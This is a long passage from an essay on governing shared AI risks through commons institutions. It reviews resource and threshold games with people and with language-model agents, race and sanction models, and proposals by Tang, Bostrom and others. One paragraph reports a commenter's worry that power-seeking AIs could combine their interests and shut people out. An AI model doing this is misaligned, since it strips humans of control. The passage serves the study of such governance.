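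*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010) summarises these early experiments. Players who decided alone took far too much. Talking face to face helped a great deal, even though players' choices stayed anonymous. Fines also reduced overuse, but the fees and fines cost players more than they gained. Players gained overall from fines only when they could also talk and decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Game theorists call such talk "cheap" because it binds nobody, and Ostrom pointed out in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states*, that its success contradicts their predictions.

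Janssen and colleagues then built a game closer to a real harvest. Five players move figures around a computer screen and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The screen starts with 210 tokens, which grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain. If everyone grabs tokens as fast as possible, the group collects little more than the first 210 in a four-minute period, or about 84 cents each. If they hold back while tokens regrow, then take all that remain just before time runs out, they can collect about 665, or $2.66 each.

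The researchers ran this game with 165 people in 33 groups. Without talk or fines, players emptied the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds. Groups that could exchange text messages before each period earned significantly more, often by agreeing to leave the tokens alone for a set time. Groups that could talk at first did not earn significantly less after they lost the chance to do so.

Fines alone did not help. A player could spend one token to take two from another player, but groups given this power halfway through collected fewer tokens than before. Fines worked better when players could also talk, although groups that had used fines cooperated less once they could neither talk nor fine.

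This may be because people learn from a fine only if they know which rule it enforces. Players who had talked mainly fined those who broke an agreement. Those who had not talked fined others for going too fast or having too many tokens, which the offender might not have considered wrong, and many avoided fining anyone for fear of retaliation. By contrast, when a guard in Hirano took someone's sickle, both knew when the reserve opened. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar experiment in which informal agreements improved cooperation, but the power to fine made no difference, whether or not there were agreements.

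These results are fairly encouraging, because AI developers can talk to one another. But the fines came from other players, not from a court or regulator, so the experiments are not evidence against a central authority. Breaking a promise also gained a player only a few cents, while a company that secretly cut its testing short might gain months on its rivals.

### When one player goes first

The players in these games all had the same access to the resource. Janssen and Anderies describe an irrigation game that researchers ran with farmers in Thailand and Colombia to study unequal access. Five players take positions A to E along an imaginary canal. In each of ten rounds, each player gets 10 tokens and decides how many to invest in maintaining the canal. If everyone invests everything, the 50 tokens produce 100 tokens' worth of water. A total investment of 20 tokens produces only 20 tokens'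 worth. Player A then takes as much water as they like, B chooses from what is left, and so on down to E. Each token is worth real money, and the farmers earned one or two days' wages for about three hours.

Players invested about 5 of their 10 tokens on average, whatever their position. If they had been purely selfish, player A would have taken all the water, so nobody downstream would have invested and everyone would have kept their 10 tokens. In the experiment, A collected about 18 tokens of water per round and player E fewer than 3. Including the 5 or so tokens each had kept, A ended a typical round with about 23 and E with fewer than 8, less than the 10 that E could have kept by investing nothing.

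Downstream players tolerated some inequality, but when the water was shared more unequally in one round, the group invested less in the next. Upstream players generally took more than an equal share but left enough to keep the others contributing.

After ten rounds, the farmers voted on whether to replace the fixed order with equal quotas, rotating turns or a random order. They most often chose rotation, but it worked badly. Players invested more when it was their turn to go first and less at other times, and whoever went first took most of the water. None of the three rules made the groups more productive, but they did make earnings more equal.

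A computer version of the experiment, played by students, tested how groups cope with shocks. It had the same five positions, but players could also send text messages before each round. After ten stable rounds, the water supply or the damage to the canal began to vary. Groups with very unequal shares in the stable rounds did significantly worse once conditions changed. A group may therefore seem to tolerate an unfair arrangement until it needs extra effort from the people who get least.

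Upstream players in these games need downstream players' tokens, just as Bali's upstream farmers need their neighbours to leave fields empty. The games are therefore a poor guide to how a leading company or state would treat rivals whose help it does not need.

### A pasture game with too little grazing

Most resource games are about people taking too much, but *Measures against the abandonment of common property summer pastures* (Baur and Nax, 2021) describes an online game about taking too little, which Baur and Nax designed using their data from Grindelwald. Each player in a group of 20 has 10 tokens, which represent cows. A token kept at home earns 1. A token on the common pasture initially earns 1.5, but earns less if the group sends more or less than 80% of its tokens there. Players then see a suggestion, which they can ignore, to spend one token on upkeep for every five they sent to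 the pasture. Upkeep raises everyone's return.

In the basic version, the average player sent 6 tokens to the pasture and kept 4. The suggested upkeep was 1.2 tokens, but players gave 1.6. Because the pasture was underused, each token there returned only about 1, so the average player ended with

4 + (6 × 1) − 1.6 = 8.4

tokens. Keeping all 10 at home would have earned 10. Like the real farmers, players were generous with upkeep but did not make full use of the pasture. However, Grindelwald's farmers sent about 87% of their animals, compared with 60% of the tokens in the game, so the game exaggerates the problem.

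Baur and Nax varied the rules and concluded that the most promising changes were to ask for more upkeep, reward people who did extra and subsidise grazing. The finding about upkeep is surprising because, in their earlier mathematical model, a heavier workload could drive farmers away. Players could ignore the request without being fined, which may explain the difference. The result is stronger evidence for asking for more voluntary help than for requiring it.

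### Games about a shared disaster

AI accidents are more like a flood that everyone has to pay to prevent than like overgrazing. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that models this kind of problem, with climate change in mind. Each of six players starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start.

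A player who pays a fair share gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the chance of disaster is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. At 50%, players do as well on average as if they had paid, and at 10% it makes financial sense to take the risk. Even at 90%, when cooperation was clearly worthwhile, only five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten reached it at 50% and none did at 10%.

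Players in that game knew exactly how much they needed to raise. In experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), groups usually avoided disaster when they knew this threshold, even if they did not know how bad the disaster would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg. Each of ten players has €31 and can contribute up to 10 cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and 10 expensive ones, at €1 each. Every player receives €0.05 for each chip that anyone contributes. If the group contributes fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15.

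Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150. If each player gives 10 cheap chips and 5 expensive ones, the group just reaches it. Each player spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends with €32.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €0.05 in returns and causes a disaster that costs them another €15. Nobody gains by doing this alone, so contributing these amounts is a Nash equilibrium. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach the threshold alone. Each player then ends with only €16, so the group still has to coordinate on the better outcome.

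Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. If the group has contributed 150 chips, one more reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That reduction is worth about €0.15 to the player who contributes the chip, who also receives €0.05 in returns. An expensive chip therefore costs the player €1 and brings back about €0.20, but it is worth about €2 to the group of ten. If all ten players contributed every chip, they would guarantee safety and each would end with €30 instead of €16. But each could then gain about €0.80 by holding back one expensive chip, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a commons problem like Hardin's pasture.

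Uncertainty about the damage need not remove the incentive to contribute. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who holds back the last chip needed saves €1 and loses at least €10. But the expected loss must be large enough to justify contributing. Milinski's groups gave up when the chance of damage was only 10%, because contributing then cost more than the expected loss.

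The same arithmetic shows how precise a warning has to be. If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, an expensive chip pays for itself when

15/w + 0.05 > 1

so w must be less than about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tried ranges of 100, 30, 20 and 10 chips, with ten groups for each. With the three wider ranges, every group suffered the disaster. With a range of 10, four groups avoided it, compared with eight when they knew the threshold exactly. The results fit the theory closely, although even the groups with a strong reason to pay often failed.

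Warnings usually arrive after people have been making decisions for a while. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such late warnings with 40 groups of six, using Milinski's contribution rules and giving each player $40. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or $108–132.

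Only the narrower warning increased cooperation. It also reduced the chance of disaster, but not reliably. The payoffs make this less surprising. When a group is nearly safe, a player with $18 left who gives another dollar reduces the chance of losing $16.20 by 1 in 24. That reduction is worth about 68 cents, less than the dollar given, so the player still has some temptation to stop.

Talk is less reliable here than in the resource games. When players know the threshold, they usually pledge what the group needs and then contribute it. When they don't, they pledge less than they proposed for the group and then contribute less than they pledged. Groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

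Hurlstone and colleagues discuss two aids that have worked when the threshold was known: pledges and interim targets. In one experiment, the computer made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Without communication, the rich players continued to give much less. When players could make pledges, the rich ones offered to make up the difference, the poor ones trusted them, and many more groups avoided disaster. In another experiment, an interim target halfway through modestly improved the chance of success. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication also helped culturally mixed groups by keeping cooperative players from giving up, though it had no effect on determined free riders.

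A shared AI hazard may have the worst features of these games, because nobody knows how much caution would be enough, or whether a sharp threshold exists. Cooperation is also easier in the games because all players suffer equally in a disaster, contributions are visible and nobody profits from a rival's restraint. Two states that distrust each other would have more reasons to withhold contributions than six students playing a game do.

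### Language models at a shared lake

Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with AI agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions and act on them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can safely take 50 tons between them, or 10 each. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A group survives if its fishery lasts 12 months.

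Piatti and colleagues also presented the same mathematical problem as sheep grazing on a pasture and as factories polluting a river. They tested each model 15 times, five times in each setting. GPT-4o did best, surviving the full year in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). The other models in the main comparison never survived that long, and several used up the resource in the first month. These models are now old, so their survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

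The findings on communication have held up better. Without discussion, the four best models overused the resource by about 22% more than with it. Most of their conversations led to an agreed limit at or below the safe level. When an agent that set out to maximise its own profit joined four established agents after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

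Piatti and colleagues also added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers present this as a test of "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also included the exact safe amount, so the agents may have benefited as much from not having to calculate it as from the moral reasoning.

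Agents did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the underlying numbers were identical, so their choices evidently depended partly on the wording. Their training text also probably includes Hardin, Ostrom and, for newer models, descriptions of GovSim itself, so an agent that limits its catch may be repeating a familiar lesson. This matters little for predicting how AI agents will behave when they share a real resource, but it makes them a poor substitute for company directors or diplomats, as does the fact that they lose nothing when the imaginary fish run out.

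The groups are also unusually uniform. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. It gives every agent in a team the same model so that differences in ability do not create leaders or exploiters. This is sensible for an experiment, but differences in ability are a large part of what makes agreements between AI companies difficult.

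### Agents that write their own laws

Later researchers have added institutions like those Ostrom studied. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a game in which agents can monitor one another, give up some of their own payoff to punish overuse, and revise their ideas about how much anyone should take. The researchers still choose which powers the agents have, whereas Ostrom was more interested in whether groups could create such rules for themselves.

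In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents that task. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, discuss what happened and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law might limit catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. The software tests each proposal and shows the agents its likely effects, and the proposal takes effect if a majority votes for it. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if it can't cover a shortage from its savings.

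Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, running each model five times in every condition. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game, with none to spare | 5.0% | 5.0% |
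| Eventually too little for all five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, 30 out of 40 runs succeeded with laws, compared with 21 without them. This improvement is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

A shared resource can collapse even when agents cooperate, because there may be too little for everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, therefore calculates whether a planner could have sustained the supply. In Rehm's scarcest fishery, the lake eventually yields at most 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. The group can survive by saving early and sharing the savings, or by expelling someone.

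The agents often proposed expulsion but rarely agreed to it. Laws that would expel a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals across the three fisheries, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Rehm then varied how one expulsion law appeared to voters. 8% voted for it when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% did when the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no one being expelled.

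Human voters may also find it easier to accept a general rule before they know whom it will hurt. If so, AI developers have a reason to agree on penalties before anyone breaks a rule. But the agents' votes are weak evidence that people vote this way, because they were very sensitive to wording. In another test, adding one sentence could change the share of agents willing to expel themselves from 2.5% to 91%.

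Rehm also tried three remedies in the scarcest fishery. Letting the models reason longer raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had expelled at least one member. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. That agent was one of the five fishers and had no better information than the others, so the result is only weak evidence about how an independent regulator would do. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised the success rate to 27.5%. The agents still had to pass laws to share the money, and in ten of the 11 successful runs they kept all five members alive.

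## Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The AI agents in the fishing games have equal access to the lake, see what everyone caught, and get a full lake again in the next run. Frontier developers and states differ in power, keep much of their work secret, and might not recover from the worst accidents. Several writers have still proposed governing AI in some of the ways villagers govern a commons.

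### Proposals that borrow from the commons

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy distinguishes "commons-governed" AI from AI controlled by private owners or regulators. Its five shared resources are data, computing power, models, knowledge (including ways of evaluating models) and energy. One example is BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer.

Garrido-Merchán argues that data can be a commons even though copying a dataset leaves the original intact, because people still have to document the dataset, host it and defend its licence, and users may leave this work to others. This is a good argument about upkeep, but it doesn't address danger, since a stranger could still use a well-maintained model for fraud. Energy is the main exception among the five, because the carbon emissions from computing harm outsiders.

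*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) deals more with harm, but mostly inside companies that use AI agents. It treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", meaning rules that change a game so that players do better by cooperating. In Ostrom's two-herder game, for example, a fine of 2 that is always imposed outweighs the one unit that a herder gains by overgrazing. If the others catch only one offence in three, the average fine is about 0.67, and the herder does better by overgrazing again.

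Harré also uses evolutionary theory to argue that good rules might spread because companies that perform better tend to grow. But this process only favours rules that help a company grow. If a developer's accidents mainly hurt other people, a careless developer may grow faster than a careful one.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, made the most local proposal in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind in 2025. Tang wants many limited AIs instead of one that manages everything. Each would look after a particular place or activity, like the *kami* of Japanese Shinto, spirits that may belong to a single river or tree. Designers would cap each AI's resources, give it an expiry date and require a new democratic decision before its task could expand. The AIs would follow shared rules when their tasks overlapped, and larger systems would step in only when local ones could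 not handle a problem.

Tang's best evidence concerns people agreeing on rules for technology. When fake investment advertisements spread in Taiwan, the organisers of a national assembly sent 200,000 text messages asking for suggestions. Then 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, discussed the problem in 44 online groups. More than 85% supported the final package, and the legislature amended the law within months. This is encouraging, but the legislature made the rules binding, so the case is better evidence for consulting people before using central authority than for doing without it.

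plex, a commenter on the talk, objected that a world of limited AIs would be unstable, because AIs that seek power tend to gain more of it, and several might combine their interests and shut people out. Another commenter replied that nobody knows how quickly this would happen, and that specialised systems might use less energy than one enormous learner. Neither argument settles whether such a world would be stable. Even if Tang's limits worked, somebody would have to stop other people from building AIs without them.

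Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* more modestly proposes letting professional bodies govern the use of AI in their own fields. Cancer doctors, for instance, learn how an AI tool behaves by using it, so a distant regulator can't know this in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and insurers could charge more when doctors ignore professional standards. But the essay leaves states to secure frontier models' weights and limit dangerous capabilities. One reader pointed out that the people in Ostrom's cases wanted their resource to last, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs.

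These writers mostly borrow Ostrom's general conclusions, and none argues in detail from subaks, alps or iriai forests. Their arguments therefore leave out details that mattered in the villages, such as pests that spread upstream or cows that neighbours could count in winter. Garrido-Merchán includes irrigation and alpine pastures in a list of lasting commons. Cosmos Institute mentions Switzerland and Japan briefly and says more about Valencia in Spain, where a water court has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. Tang uses a local irrigation system as an example of a small task for an AI.

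*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) turns seven historical political institutions into structures for teams of AI agents and compares how well the teams perform. The structure made a large difference, but the best one depended on the task and the models' ability. This is a reason to doubt that any one arrangement, village or imperial, will suit every AI problem.

### The case for central control

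*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that self-government may not be enough. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance.

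His examples involve different kinds of danger. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, even a few people who wanted to use one could destroy cities, so police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. If powerful states could each gain by striking first, or if millions of people each gained from doing slight damage to the climate, the bigger need would be a global body that could make them cooperate.

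The argument is strongest against relying on village-style fines. A bottle of sake was a reasonable penalty in Hirano because each theft of grass did little harm. If 1,000 people would use an AI model to attempt mass murder and a community stopped 99% of them, which would be excellent enforcement by village standards, ten would still make the attempt.

In its most extreme form, Bostrom's remedy would have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could watch for anyone preparing to cause mass destruction. He acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny. He also presents the vulnerable world only as a hypothesis, so his argument doesn't show that every AI hazard needs this much control.

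Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) weigh a less drastic form of centralisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They draw on the history of international bodies that govern trade, the environment and other matters. A single AI organisation could have more political influence, avoid duplicated work and make it harder for countries to pick whichever forum has the weakest rules. It could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might discourage countries from joining. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but locking in a bad one could be worse than having many separate bodies. They advise watching whether the present scattered arrangements organise themselves or prove inadequate.

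A world authority would also have to be created by agreement among governments with no ruler above them. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, point out that treaties depend on voluntary assent, which lets a government hold out for special privileges before it joins. Central control could solve the enforcement problem once it existed, but creating it would run into the same problem of governments holding out. This objection is much weaker within a country, because courts and legislatures can already bind the developers who work there.

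### The two-farmer game with two AI developers

The game used to explain why Balinese farmers share water can also illustrate when a leading AI developer would help a trailing one. Suppose each developer stops releasing new models for part of the year to test and repair its existing ones, and chooses one of two periods for this pause. The numbers below come from the farming example and are not estimates of anything real.

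If both pause at the same time, the follower cannot catch up and loses 0.6 of a possible 1. If they pause at different times, the follower can catch up, but one of them is always releasing something new, and each loses 0.4 from the resulting accidents. The last two rows of the table use different assumptions about who suffers from the accidents.

| Situation | Pausing together (leader, follower) | Pausing at different times (leader, follower) | Outsiders' loss at different times |
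|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents cost each developer 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |
| Accidents cost each developer 0.7 | 1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 |
| Accidents cost only the follower 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 | 0 |
| Accidents cost each developer 0.1 and outsiders 0.6 | 1, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first two rows work as they did for the farmers. In the first, the leader has to give up 0.2, perhaps by sharing safety tools or computing power, before the follower will keep to a joint pause. In the second, the leader and follower only need to agree on a date.

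If the leader is safe from the follower's accidents, it has no reason to give up anything, so the follower goes its own way and earns 0.6. If the follower lost 0.7 from accidents instead, it would want to pause with the leader, but the leader still wouldn't care, and any small inconvenience could make it ignore the agreement. A state that thinks its defences can stop whatever a rival releases is in a similar position to the leader, as is an upstream farmer whose fields no pest can reach.

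If outsiders bear most of the harm, both developers may be content with a bad arrangement. Left alone, they would choose their periods at random, as the farmers did, and the leader would average 0.95 and the follower 0.65. If they always paused together, the leader would gain only 0.05 and the follower would lose 0.25, so the leader wouldn't pay the follower enough to agree. Even if the developers could keep any promise they made to each other, they would have no reason to promise to pause together, although doing so would raise the total for everyone, including outsiders, from 1.3 to 1.4.

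A court or regulator could make each developer pay 0.3 of the outsiders' loss. Each developer would then lose 0.4 from an accident again, and the leader would have some reason to help the follower. The developers would still need to bargain with each other, but this use of central authority would give them a reason to do so.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 affected both an outsider, who suffered the break-in, and OpenAI itself, which then delayed its own training runs. How well the Balinese comparison works depends on how much of the harm from an accident falls on the developers, and nobody has measured this.

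### Models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams of developers racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

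If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the Nash equilibrium for n teams is

s = μ/(n × e)

up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the figure is 80%. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they both choose full safety. A wider range of capabilities helps as well, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the winner.

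When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the follower can overtake a leader that is too careful by taking more risk. The highest safety level at which the leader can prevent this is its lead divided by e. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

This result suggests that openness doesn't always help. But it concerns information about who is ahead, whereas village monitors reported who was breaking the rules. Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once and can't punish each other. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing developers' capabilities, but not to hide their safety tests.

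*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models more varied races. Developers work over many rounds, choose whether to take precautions, and copy competitors who do well. Skipping precautions makes them faster but can lead to a disaster that wipes out their gains. Suppose the race is short, the prize is large and a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, the developers as a group earn more per unit of time by being careless. Above 78%, careful behaviour tends to spread by itself. Between the two, carelessness spreads even though the developers would all earn more if they were all careful.

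Han and colleagues conclude that regulating every race the same way could do harm, because some low-risk races benefit from speed. In longer races, encouraging more risk would sometimes even raise the total gains. But the calculation counts only the developers' gains and leaves out everyone else, which is the only reason a one-in-three chance of disaster can look acceptable. Because the thresholds show only when developers' private interests conflict with one another, they are no guide to how much danger the public should accept.

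*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), a later paper by Han and colleagues, models developers who choose whether to promise to act safely. Other developers or an institution then punish those who break the promise. In short races, this worked well across the full range of risks studied, while punishing all risk-taking sometimes held back useful work. This result fits the laboratory experiments in which fines helped when players had first agreed what the fines were for. But the model assumes that someone can tell when a promise has been broken, which is difficult when safety testing happens inside a company.

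A limit on total risk could still leave a race in place. Ostrom and colleagues explain that catch limits protected halibut in the north Pacific for decades, but fishers competed to catch as much as they could before others did. This endangered them, wasted money and lowered the quality of the fish. Individual quotas later removed much of the reason to hurry. A cap on risky AI projects would create the same kind of race if places under it went to whoever started first.

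### Local and global sanctions

In *A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons* (2013), Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco compared local and global punishment with climate agreements in mind. In their model, small groups try to avoid a possible disaster, and each succeeds only if enough of its members contribute. Some members also pay for an institution that fines those who don't contribute, but it operates only when enough people pay for it. Everyone tends to copy those who do well, and occasionally people change their behavior at random.

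Local institutions, each serving one group, produced widespread cooperation more often than a single global institution. Their advantage was greatest when people thought the risk was low. The global institution brought only slight improvements.

A global institution can be harder to start than one for a smaller group. Suppose 100 countries are divided into ten groups of ten, and an institution needs support from a quarter of the countries it covers. Three countries can start one for their own group, but a global one needs 25. A country thinking of joining the global effort may reasonably doubt that its support will matter.

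The result supports starting with small agreements instead of waiting for a global one. It is weaker evidence against a central authority, because the global institution in the model depends on volunteers and can't tax anyone. The model also confines each disaster to the group that failed to prevent it. If an AI accident in one country can harm careful developers in another, a local institution can work as intended and still leave its members in danger.

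### Six conditions and four hazards

The table compares the main conditions that helped villages with the four kinds of shared AI hazard. These are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Accidents | Skipped testing | Misuse of released models | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Visible conduct | Partly | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Repeated dealings | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |
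| Frequent, survivable failures | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Slow change | No | No | No | No |
| Dependence on the resource | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly |

**Clear membership.** The psychologist Paul Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined how far Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and the risks of new technologies. He thought most could apply with changes, but rejected the first, clear boundaries, because it isn't meaningful to draw one around the users of something like the global climate. That is too pessimistic for the risk of frontier developers skipping tests, since there are fewer of them than farmers in a typical subak. Accidents are harder to confine to one group, because less advanced developers may later build equally dangerous models. For misuse and software flaws, the group can't include everyone who adds to the risk, because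 criminals won't join a group that wants to stop them.

A closed group would also protect its members' privileges, as many villages did. Ostrom and colleagues note that governments usually assign rights to those who have used a resource in the past. Latecomers may then have to pay a high price or stay out. If developers received permits for large training runs based on how much computing power they had used before, today's leaders would get most of them.

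**Visible conduct.** A neighbour could count the cows in a barn, but a rival developer can't easily tell whether a company has finished its safety tests and may see only the release date. The company best placed to report a problem also has a reason to hide it. Stern noticed the same conflict among heavy users of global resources, and so wanted monitors who are independent of the users and answer to everyone affected. This differs substantially from Ostrom's principle, which allows users to monitor one another.

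Another approach, based on Törbel's winter rule, is to limit something hard to judge by counting something easier. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the chips used to train advanced AI are relatively easy to detect and count. An AI version of the winter rule might allow a developer to train only as many large models as its independent testers could examine, just as the supply of hay limited the number of cows. However, better methods can produce a more capable model from the same chips, just as manure could increase the supply of hay enough to feed more cows than the alp could support.

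An accident is more visible than a skipped test if it affects someone outside the company, but a developer may be able to conceal one that doesn't. Once someone has downloaded a model, they can misuse it on a private computer. Programmers can see published repairs to software flaws, but not the flaws that an attacker is keeping secret.

The largest developers deal with the same rivals, suppliers and governments year after year, which gives them some reason to keep promises. For example, if the leader in the first row of the developers' game offers the follower help worth 0.15 to pause with it, the leader earns 0.85 and the follower 0.55 in each round, compared with averages of 0.8 and 0.5 without an agreement.

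The follower can earn 0.6 by breaking the agreement once, which is 0.05 more than it earns by keeping it. If cooperation then ends, the follower loses 0.05 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile for the follower if there is always at least an even chance of another round. The leader can gain 0.15 by withholding its help, so it needs at least a 75% chance of another round for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile.

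Farmers who share a canal don't expect one good harvest to end their need for neighbours, but a developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent advantage may see a much smaller chance that later dealings with other developers will matter. Agreements would then become least reliable just as the models became most dangerous. People who misuse released models are often strangers who can disappear afterwards. The maintainers of shared software and the researchers who report flaws do deal with one another repeatedly, but their relationship has no effect on attackers.

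Villages' failures were frequent and survivable, so villagers could learn from a bad opening date or a poor harvest and try again. Ostrom and colleagues argue that allowing many local systems to experiment makes it much less likely that all the resources in a region will fail together. Suppose ten separate villages each have a 10% chance of ruining their pasture. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Having separate villages therefore protects the region as long as the damage stays in one village. But if any AI developer's failure could harm everybody, the relevant figure is the 65%, and having ten independent developers increases the danger.

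Ostrom and colleagues worried, as did Stern, that having only one planet leaves little room for such experiments. Many AI failures, though, are still small enough to learn from. Software flaws provide frequent lessons, and fraud with released models can show how criminals work. Developers survived the July accident, which gave them a warning. Skipping tests may also produce near misses, but a developer that skips them without harm may conclude that they were unnecessary. Small failures may also reveal little about the worst ones.

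**Slow change.** None of the four hazards meets this condition. Törbel's villagers wrote their main rules over about fifty years, and Alanya's fishers needed a decade to perfect their rota. AI developers may replace a model before anyone has worked out how to govern it. Ostrom and colleagues warned in 1999 that learning by doing becomes harder when past lessons stop applying. *Generic Lessons about Risks*, a Wilson Center study of risky technologies in the United States, observes that the organisations producing breakthroughs seem more flexible than those that have to anticipate the consequences.

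Stern therefore added planned revision to the list of principles. Rules could be reviewed on fixed dates, or change automatically when tests reveal a new capability. This would help with outdated rules, but not with a danger that develops between meetings. A small committee with the power to act at once could respond faster, but it would centralise more authority.

**Dependence on the resource.** For a shared danger, the resource is the total risk that a society will tolerate. Ostrom and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept limits when much of their livelihood depends on what the limits protect. Frontier developers depend on public trust and on governments that let them operate. But global companies can avoid some costs by moving to another country or line of business, as Stern points out, while a herder in Törbel had far fewer choices.

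Stern suggests that reputation can partly replace direct dependence, because a company may accept costly rules to keep its customers and investors. Reputation gives a company more reason to prevent accidents that people will hear about than to run tests it could skip without anyone knowing. It does not deter an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model.

Software flaws most resemble Bali's pests. Developers, banks, hospitals and governments often run the same programs, so a flaw that one organisation leaves open can help an attacker reach the others. Large groups also have experience maintaining such software. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, the researcher David Rozas and colleagues adapt Stern's list to online projects such as Firefox and Apache. They drop his objection that people can't learn from experience, because these projects have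 developed ways of passing on what works. The projects' volunteers can't control attackers, but they have good reason to share repairs with everyone who uses the program, including their rivals.

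## What AI developers and governments have coordinated so far

Companies in two American industries, nuclear power and chemicals, had to manage a shared danger decades before AI developers did.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American nuclear operator, including the careful ones, because the public could turn against them all. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect each member's reactors about every two years. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of these changes, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

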